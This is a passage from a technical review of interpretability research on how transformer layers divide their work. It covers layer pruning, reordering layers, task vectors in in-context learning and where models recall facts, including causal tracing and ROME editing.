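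Representations of the same question in two languages became more alike through the early layers, stayed alike through the middle and diverged near the output. Different questions in the same language showed the opposite pattern. Shao and colleagues infer that the early layers turn language into concepts, the middle layers reason with those concepts, and the last layers turn the result back into words. They call these stages conceptualization, reasoning and textualization.

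The curves show that the middle layers depend less on the language of the question. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because layers that only held the question's topic would produce the same pattern.

The two accounts conflict over the later layers. Shao and colleagues call a reasoning layer idle if the cosine similarity between its input and output is above 0.95, and in one case layers 23 to 28 meet this criterion. Lad and colleagues found prediction neurons to be densest 85% of the way up. The two models have 32 and 28 layers, so that point falls within layers 23 to 28 in either one. Layers that Shao and colleagues call idle are therefore forming the prediction on Lad and colleagues' account. Which account is right depends partly on whether a small change to the residual stream is unimportant, as many pruning studies also assume.

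### How many layers a model can lose

A model with fewer layers takes less compute to run, so engineers have tried removing many layers at once. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they chose the block of n whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions. They then did a little fine-tuning to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

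On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy barely changed until a critical fraction of the layers had been removed, then fell abruptly to chance. That fraction was 45 to 55% in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. In Llama 2 70B, simply removing the deepest layers, except the very last, worked almost as well after fine-tuning. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers and found that those in the second half matter less to later computation.

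If every model finished the work needed for MMLU at the same relative depth, they should all tolerate losing about the same fraction of their deep layers. That fraction is roughly the same for the three Llama 2 models, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers, but it differs between model families by more than a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the method, because a few shallow blocks in Qwen also have similar inputs and outputs, and removing them may do more harm than their similarity suggests.

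Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

They removed the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. With about a quarter of the layers gone, two Llama 2 and two Baichuan2 models kept 85 to 92% of their average benchmark score. But the 7-billion-parameter models did far worse at summarization. On XSum, a test of summarizing news articles, Llama 2 7B fell from 19.4 to 0.67 and Baichuan2 7B from 20.8 to 0.04. The 13-billion-parameter models kept more than half of their XSum scores.

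The last layer was an exception to the rule that deep layers are expendable. Men and colleagues measured its importance with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. Removing the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only that layer's attention raised it to 7.65, and removing only its MLP to 12.35. They conclude that the final MLP works as part of the output head. If so, every model would have at least one layer at a fixed distance from the output, as in the mixed case where only the middle of the stack stretches.

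Multiple-choice tests understate the harm from pruning, since the right option only has to outrank a few others. A model with half its layers may still pass such a test, but it is much worse at predicting text. Gromov and colleagues found that next-token loss kept rising as they removed layers, though slowly when they fine-tuned the pruned model. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, halved the depth of thirteen models and fine-tuned them briefly. Even with the pruning method they propose, perplexity was 2.7 to 6.6 times its original value.

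Cosine similarity can make an essential layer look unimportant. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer can change its input by an arbitrarily small amount and still be essential. They construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which deleting the layer with the lowest importance score, as measured by cosine similarity, reduces accuracy to zero. That layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

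Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy after deletion was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Nearly identical inputs and outputs are therefore not enough to show that Shao and colleagues' idle layers do nothing.

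### Running layers out of order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers as well as removing them. Working mainly with Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, they ran these layers in reverse order, in random order, and in parallel. In the parallel version, every layer received the same input and the model averaged their outputs. They also replaced all the middle layers with copies of the centre layer.

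Performance declined gradually under most of these changes. Reversing or shuffling the middle layers did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contribute when they run out of order. This fits Lad and colleagues' results from swapping adjacent layers, and it counts against a strict pipeline in which each middle layer needs the output of the one before.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage. If the middle layers were interchangeable, this would have changed little, so they must do different things even though they work in a shared space. The size of the damage probably overstates how different they are, because skipping the layers also removes whatever they do but hurts less. Sun and colleagues found that running the same layer repeatedly pushes the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive.

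They also plotted performance against the percentage of middle layers skipped for Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers, and the curves were similar. The same-fraction rule would predict this similarity for the tolerant middle layers.

The two ends of the network behaved differently. Sun and colleagues grouped layers by the similarity of their activations in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The final group was a single layer at every size, and the first group took up a smaller share of the larger models. The researchers summarize the first group as growing in proportion to depth, but their detailed description fits the mixed case better.

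### Why mathematics suffers most

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the finding that models tolerate changes to their middle layers. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, began to fall as soon as they began removing layers. Sun and colleagues also saw some of their steepest declines on GSM8K, and when they ran layers in parallel, it was the only benchmark on which scores did not decline gradually.

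Errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution, which may be part of the explanation. If a model gets each of eight steps right 99% of the time, it finishes correctly 92% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes correctly only 43% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues also let the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy still held steady over a wide range of pruning.

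Gromov and colleagues suggest instead that the deeper layers are for reasoning and the shallower ones for knowledge. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, also fell as soon as they began removing layers. But Hinostroza and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could lose 22% of its layers and stay above 75% on HellaSwag if they chose which layers to remove by the measured loss of accuracy rather than by cosine similarity. At least part of the apparent need for every deep layer therefore came from removing the wrong ones.

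Deleting a layer can damage mathematics much more than factual recall. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting certain layers cut accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80%, while comparable deletions cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by at most 10 to 30%. The same layers were critical for mathematics in the base models and in versions with three kinds of further training, including reinforcement learning.

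In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to arithmetic itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting a layer near the middle still substantially reduced accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they ran some of Llama 2 7B's layers in parallel. The model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

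Arithmetic has little room for approximation because a wrong digit spoils every later step, whereas a summary can survive a slightly different choice of words. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar weakness in code, where deleting certain layers made models lose track of which brackets they had opened. The format of the test matters too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early layers from the same Llama model lowers its score by up to six points on MathQA, where the model chooses from a list of answers.

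Fine-tuning doesn't fully repair the loss. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. So the remaining layers could not easily learn to replace the removed ones, at least with this amount of training.

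### Similar layers that are not neighbours

A stage is by definition a run of adjacent layers, but Usama and Jung challenge the assumption that similar layers are adjacent. They compared every pair of layers in each of their thirteen models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. They counted pairs scoring at least 0.8 as similar, and report that similar pairs of non-adjacent layers outnumber similar pairs of adjacent layers by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9.

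This ratio compares raw counts, and there are far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. A model with L layers has L − 1 adjacent pairs and (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 others. Dividing each count by the number of possible pairs gives a different picture:

| Model | Layers | Similar adjacent pairs | Similar non-adjacent pairs | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 |
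| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 |

Adjacent layers are more likely to be similar than non-adjacent layers in twelve of the models. In Gemma the two are equally likely to be similar, but only because every pair passes the threshold, even the first and last layers. The ratio is therefore no reason to reject contiguous stages. Many of the non-adjacent pairs may also be only two or three layers apart, as expected within a long stage.

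Usama and Jung also found that in Qwen2.5-7B the first three layers group with the last three. Their similar activations don't mean that these six layers form a single stage, because the layers at the two ends have different inputs and functions, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tested. Usama and Jung also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before comparing layers, which discards much of the information about what a layer does to individual tokens.

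### Removable layers and matching stages

Layers can be removable for reasons unrelated to sharing a function. For example, if we can delete layer 24 of a 32-layer model and layer 60 of an 80-layer model with little harm, that doesn't show that they belong to the same stage, even though both are 75% of the way up.

Lad and colleagues suggest that parallel routes and self-repair, in which later layers compensate, both help to explain their results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a simpler explanation. Some attention heads put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text, and removing them hardly affects accuracy. These heads are concentrated in the deeper layers.

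The length of the residual stream can also make late layers look unimportant. In models that normalise only a sublayer's input, the stream tends to grow as layers add to it. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already there, and ignore the embedding. After l layers the stream has length √l, and the cosine similarity between the next layer's input and output is

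√l / √(l + 1)

An addition of the same size turns the residual stream by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, giving a Block Influence of 0.11, but by only 11 degrees after 28 layers, giving a Block Influence of 0.02.

In this simplified model, the size of the turn depends on the layer's index, not its relative depth. An 80-layer model would have a larger share of layers that barely turn the stream, and could probably lose a larger fraction of its layers. Gromov and colleagues found that the larger and deeper Llama 2 models tolerated pruning better, although they suggest other explanations, such as smaller models having been trained for longer relative to their size. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, and the last MLPs add especially large ones. Still, the example shows that deep layers can be expendable without a special late stage.

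Men and colleagues provide some support for this kind of explanation. They found that a layer's input and output are more alike in models that normalise before each sublayer than in models that normalise afterwards. Mamba, which has no attention sublayers, also kept 90% of its average score when they removed a quarter of its layers, so tolerance of missing layers is not unique to the stages of a transformer.

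A model also has no single fixed set of removable layers. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that the layers that appear redundant in Llama and Qwen can change substantially with the objective used to identify them. Hinostroza and colleagues report that the effect of deleting a layer can also depend on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by about 1% on a coding one. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the same mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the coding one.

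A better test would be to delete the proposed counterparts and see whether the same abilities suffer. A rough version of this is possible for mathematics. Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers were layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, that is a relative depth of at least 0.82 in Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.59 in Llama. None of the three matching rules pairs either Llama layer with Qwen's layer 23. This isn't conclusive, because deletion finds only the layers whose loss a model can't compensate for, and the two models may have backups for different parts of the same calculation. But the effect is specific and repeatable on the same tasks, and it occurs at different relative depths in the two models.

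## Where a model works out which task it is doing

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it continues with "slow", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. The last arrow doesn't identify the task by itself, so attention has to move that information from the examples to the arrow at some depth. Three groups of researchers looked for that depth in 2023 and 2024, and their results are often summarized as showing that models infer the task in the early or middle layers.

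### Moving the antonym task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the first L layers compress the examples S into a single vector θ, and that the remaining layers apply it to the query x:

θ = A(S)

answer = f(x, θ)

To test this on antonyms, they give the model several example pairs followed by a dummy query, an unrelated word that keeps the real query out of the task vector θ. They save the activation at the last arrow after layer L as θ. They then give the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", and replace the activation at its arrow after layer L with θ, which is a form of activation patching. If the model answers "slow", θ must have carried the task.

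They repeat this for every layer L and keep the one that works best. In LLaMA 13B, a 40-layer model from Meta, accuracy on antonyms was 19% with no examples, 74% with the task vector and 80% with the examples in the prompt. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 28 to 60 layers, task vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy reached with examples in the prompt. The later layers seem to use the vector rather than go back to the examples. When the prompt's examples gave the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from examples giving the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

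The best L is high enough that the vector already contains the task, but low enough that the layers that apply the task haven't yet run. It may therefore be some way above the layer where the model first identifies the task.

Todd, Li and colleagues began with a similar experiment in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged the last token's activation over many antonym prompts and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new word without examples. When they did this at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

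To find the attention heads that carry information about the task, they then recorded each head's average output on antonym prompts. They gave the model a prompt with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed a pattern, then replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

In GPT-J, the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks were mostly in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector. On queries GPT-J could answer when it had ten examples, adding this vector at layer 9 raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began by asking what a word means, adding the vector raised how often GPT-J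 gave the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Todd and colleagues decided in advance to insert the vector about a third of the way up the model, so their results don't show that the best layer is at the same relative depth in every model. They do show that this is early enough for the later layers to use the vector. The residual stream carries an added vector upward, so a vector inserted at layer 9 is still available at layer 12. The model itself may not normally have identified the task until layer 12.

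### Hiding the examples partway up

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, did the reverse by removing access to the examples. Their prompts contained five translated sentences and a new sentence to translate. From a chosen layer upward, they stopped the new sentence and its translation from attending to the examples by setting the relevant attention weights to zero. If the model still translates as well as usual, everything it needs from the examples has reached the other tokens before that layer.

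When the examples are masked from the lowest layers onward, the model can't translate at all. As the starting layer moves up, translation quality rises steeply over a few layers and then levels off. The plateau starts at the layer after which the model no longer needs the examples. The model still reads the new sentence beyond that point. In a control that masked the new sentence too, translation needed access to the input until a much later layer, and in some models it never fully recovered.

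A later version of the work, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models*, added newer models and code generation. The table shows the masking results alongside the vector results.

| Method and task | Model | Layers | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector, 18 short tasks | LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B | 32, 40 and 60 | Similar peak in all three | See below |
| Function vector, six word tasks (layer chosen in advance) | GPT-J | 28 | 9 | 0.32 |
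| Same | GPT-NeoX | 44 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Same | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 0.33 |
| Examples hidden, English to French | LLaMA 7B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Examples hidden, French to English | LLaMA 7B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Examples hidden, English to French | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Examples hidden, French to English | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Examples hidden, both directions | BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 0.50–0.67 |
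| Examples hidden, both directions | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 | 0.78 |
| Examples hidden, writing code | StarCoder2 3B | 30 | 19 | 0.63 |

### The same fraction or the same layer number?

GPT-Neo and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, so all three matching rules pair their same-numbered layers. Yet their plateaus are nine layers apart for translation into French and twelve for translation into English. Sia and colleagues could not explain such differences by model size or architecture.

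Part of the gap comes from measuring where the process ends. Sia and colleagues also switched off attention in one layer at a time, which hurt GPT-Neo's translations most around layers 10 to 15, a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.47. Quality also rose most steeply there as the mask moved up, so GPT-Neo seems to complete most of the process well before its plateau. In LLaMA 7B, the sensitive layers were 15 to 18, right up to the plateau. GPT-Neo is therefore earlier than LLaMA 7B when compared by most sensitive layers, but later when compared by plateau.

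Hendel and colleagues report that accuracy peaks at a similar intermediate layer regardless of how many layers a model has. "Similar" could mean a similar layer number or a similar fraction of the model's depth. The first reading would support the same-index rule. A peak at layer 14, for example, would be 0.44 of the way through the 32-layer LLaMA, 0.35 through the 40-layer one and 0.23 through the 60-layer one. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same finding once as occurring in approximately the middle layers and once as occurring in the early layers.

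A later study of Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model, gives another reason to consider the same-index rule. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features, to separate features that detect a task in the examples from features that trigger it at the arrow. Disabling the detection features also disabled the trigger features. They took their task vectors from layer 12 of 18, a relative depth of 0.67, which was one of several middle layers where the vectors worked well.

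Todd and colleagues had also used layer 12 for their antonym experiment in GPT-J, but in that model it is at a relative depth of 0.43. The two studies added averaged activations in much the same way, and Kharlapenko and colleagues built their tasks from Todd and colleagues' data. The matching layer number fits the same-index rule, but two models are very few, and neighbouring layers also worked in Gemma. The masking results can't settle the question, because nearly all of those models have 30 or 32 layers. Repeating one experiment on models from the same family with 20, 40 and 80 layers would be much more informative.

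### Beyond single words

Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and they warn that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. Classifying whole sentences is slightly more complex. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) asked when the model has an answer that doesn't yet depend on the words it must use to express it.

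One experiment uses two prompts whose examples label whether one sentence follows from another. The first prompt's labels are "true" and "false", and the second uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The prompts end with different test sentences, chosen so that the model answers "true" to the first and "dog" to the second. The researchers then copy the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second. In Gemma 7B, which has 28 layers, copying it before layer 18 usually leaves the answer as "dog". Copying it at layers 18 to 20 gives "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly every setting, so the activation carries the judgement and the second prompt supplies the word for it. Copying it at later layers increasingly gives "true", because the activation already contains the word.

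Layers 18 to 20 are at a relative depth of 0.64 to 0.71. Tao and colleagues found the change at similar layers within each of four models, whether the task was logical inference, sentiment or topic. But the change marks where the model has an answer, and it may have identified the task much earlier. The result is therefore an upper limit on the depth of task recognition, and is compatible with recognition at 0.4.

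Yang and colleagues had more control because they trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, the model sees pairs x and y with y = w · x and has to infer the hidden weights w. The best task vector in a 3-layer model was usually at layer 2 (relative depth 0.67). When they changed the rule to y = sin(w · x) and used a 6-layer model, the best layer was usually 3 (0.50). On a task of multiplying and shifting whole numbers, the best task vector was in or near the last layer.

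They conclude that the location depends on the task. That is plausible, but the first comparison also changes the number of layers, and the model for the whole-number task had wider vectors. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) also allows for this by selecting a separate task-vector layer for each task.

Yang and colleagues' results from deeper models are stronger evidence against a fixed relative depth. On the linear task, models with four or more layers had no clear best layer, and the task information appeared to be spread over several. In 8-layer models, inserting a task vector worked barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded a usable task vector at a layer of their choice. This worked at middle and later layers, and the models learned from examples about as well as before. So the same architecture can form a task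 vector at a range of depths, and ordinary training may not produce a clear one at all.

The evidence indicates that information about the task reaches the last token before the model selects a word. It doesn't support a common relative depth for this step, since estimates run from about a third of the way through the layers to more than three quarters. GPT-J and Gemma 1 2B differ even on short word tasks. "Early to middle" is also too narrow a range, because *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that the higher layers of Gemma 2 2B combine the examples to identify the task.

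### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Most of these experiments use tasks the model probably saw in training, such as antonyms and translation, so the examples in the prompt only have to indicate which task to do. If the examples define a new rule, the model has to learn it from the prompt and may do so without forming a task vector.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies 2-layer transformers trained on sequences from K random processes, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The paper covers both the case where a model memorizes the K processes and recognizes which one produced a sequence, and the case where a model estimates the next-symbol probabilities from the sequence itself.

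The memorizing models do something close to what Hendel and colleagues proposed. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector λ. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors, and its MLP combines the average φ with the current symbol to make a prediction:

φ = average of λ(previous symbol, current symbol) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current symbol, φ)

Here φ is a task vector. When the researchers replaced it with one from a different process, the model predicted according to that process.

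The models that estimate probabilities from scratch use attention differently. If the current symbol is B, the second layer finds earlier Bs and retrieves the symbols that followed them. The model can use these to predict the next symbol without summarizing the whole process, so it has no separate step of identifying the task for a researcher to locate.

The method a model learned depended on its training. Below about 94 processes, the models went on to memorize. Above that number, they learned to estimate. With up to roughly 7,000 processes, though, they appeared to return to memorizing if training went on long enough. Both methods need the second layer's attention, but a 2-layer model can't show how either would be distributed across the layers of a deeper model. The results show that two models with the same architecture can solve the same kind of problem in different ways.

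A search for task vectors can also miss a task that the model has identified. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from those in the original prompt. They predicted that one vector would therefore fail on certain tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, and confirmed this in real language models. When inserting a vector fails at every layer, the task may not fit into one vector.

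### Instructions instead of examples

People usually give a model instructions rather than examples, but there is less evidence on instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions and found that these vectors improved accuracy on prompts without examples. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the attention heads that carried the task from instructions only partly overlapped with those that carried it from examples.

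*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the attention heads behind function vectors with heads that represent a concept the same way whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. The two groups were in similar layers, but the top 20 heads of each barely overlapped. Finding two kinds of task information at the same depth is therefore poor evidence that one mechanism handles both.

The masking experiments suggest that instructions can change the depth as well. When Sia and colleagues hid the examples but left a written instruction visible, GPT-Neo and BLOOM reached their normal translation quality with the mask starting at a lower layer. Neither could translate from the instruction alone, so the instruction was helping them use examples they had already partly processed. Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version levelled off at about the same layer, although the tuned version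 did better with early masks when the instruction was left visible. The models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiments used short translation prompts, whereas current models often receive pages of instructions.

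## Where a model recalls facts

To answer a prompt, a model often has to recall a fact as well as identify the task. For example, to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", it has to recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers call the Space Needle the subject, "is in the city of" the relation, and Seattle the attribute. The subject comes at the start of the prompt, but the model has to produce the attribute at the final token, "of". Information therefore has to move between tokens as well as up through the layers, so "the layer where the model recalls the fact" could refer to any of several events.

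### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for these events in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. First, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. Next, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer:

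indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a late activation at the final token recovered much of this loss, as expected. But Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the single activation at layer 15 (relative depth 0.31) recovered 8.7 points.

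They then restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention sublayers separately. Restoring a single sublayer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17 (0.35), while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the final token, attention had the larger effect, which peaked around layer 32 (0.67). These centres are approximate because each window covers a fifth of the stack.

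To check that the effect depended on the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored an activation at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model produce the correct answer. Holding attention at its noisy values had no similar effect. They concluded that middle MLPs recall the fact while the model processes the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the final token.

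Their next test was to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix W in an MLP as a memory that maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector v, which represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that

new W · k = v

while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

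Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers. The same two sites appeared, but the effects peaked at different layers, and attention in the first few layers played a larger part. They suggest this is because shallower models have fewer layers in which to process a name. But GPT-NeoX has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so depth is unlikely to be the main reason.

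### Enrichment and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what the subject's vector contains and when that information reaches the final token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They stopped the final token from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the relation tokens cut the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject tokens cut it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in higher layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject does.

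To see what the subject's vector contains, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of these 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject rises through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

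Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so in a prompt that begins with "The Space Needle", the subject's vector can't contain any information about which attribute will be needed. It therefore makes sense for the model to load many attributes at once.

The model then has to select one of them at the final token. In 68.2% of prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention sublayer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't just copying the top-ranked token from it. Enrichment still mattered, because extraction fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention sublayers an early version of that vector.

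Some of the knowledge seems to be stored in the attention heads. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head already mapped the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, most of these heads are in layers 24 to 45, at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.94. One fact can therefore depend on MLPs in the lower half of the model and attention heads in the upper half.

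### What "stored" means

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME and a related method usually edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The edits worked anyway. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At most layers, the strength of the tracing effect was almost uncorrelated with the edit's success, and at layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

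When an editing method works at almost every layer, its results vary too little for tracing to predict much. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

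They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that an edit to one can override the others. The residual stream makes this plausible. If layers 5 to 9 each add a vector that favours "Seattle", a large enough vector favouring "Paris" from layer 3 or 13 can outweigh them.

Saying that a fact is "stored" in a layer can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. The layer's activation may carry the fact, which causal tracing measures. The layer's weights may supply it, which tracing alone can't show, although the experiment with noisy MLP outputs comes closer. Or changing the layer's weights may change the answer, which is all that a successful edit shows. Meng and colleagues' edit at layer 18 is good evidence that the layer can hold a fact about the Space Needle, but not that the original fact was stored there.

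In newer models, the weights that supply a fact also seem to be spread over several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's activation at one layer and fed it unchanged to all the later ones. The earliest layer at which they could freeze it and still get the right answer was on average 4.61 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B (a relative depth of 0.14) and 7.97 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B (0.22).

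Hochman and colleagues then searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject. The set averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, often with gaps between them. For more than 80% of facts in each model, a different set also worked and ended much deeper, at an average of layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. These alternative sets shifted deeper still when the researchers changed the input to the skipped layers. They don't know whether the models use these sets in ordinary runs. But if several sets of layers can produce the same fact, that may help explain why an edit can succeed far from the layers that tracing identifies.

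The frozen-activation result also allows a small test of the matching rules. Llama's average of 4.61 translates to 4.6 in Qwen under the same-index rule, 5.2 under the same-fraction rule and 8.6 under the same-distance rule. The same-distance value is closest to Qwen's measured 7.97, but this is weak evidence for the rule because it comes from one pair of averages, and the two models differ in family and training.

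### Two facts in a row

Some questions require a model to use one fact to find another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon, then Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for both names inside six models. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it, and recorded the first layer whose activation led the model to produce each name. They also removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, because it might get those right without the intermediate step.

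For questions the models answered correctly, the average layers were as follows, with relative depth in brackets:

| Model | Layers | "John Lennon" readable at "Imagine" | "Yoko Ono" readable at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 16.2 (0.51) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 16.9 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 13.5 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 30.7 (0.38) |
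| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (0.17) | 14.1 (0.44) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (0.14) | 13.5 (0.38) |

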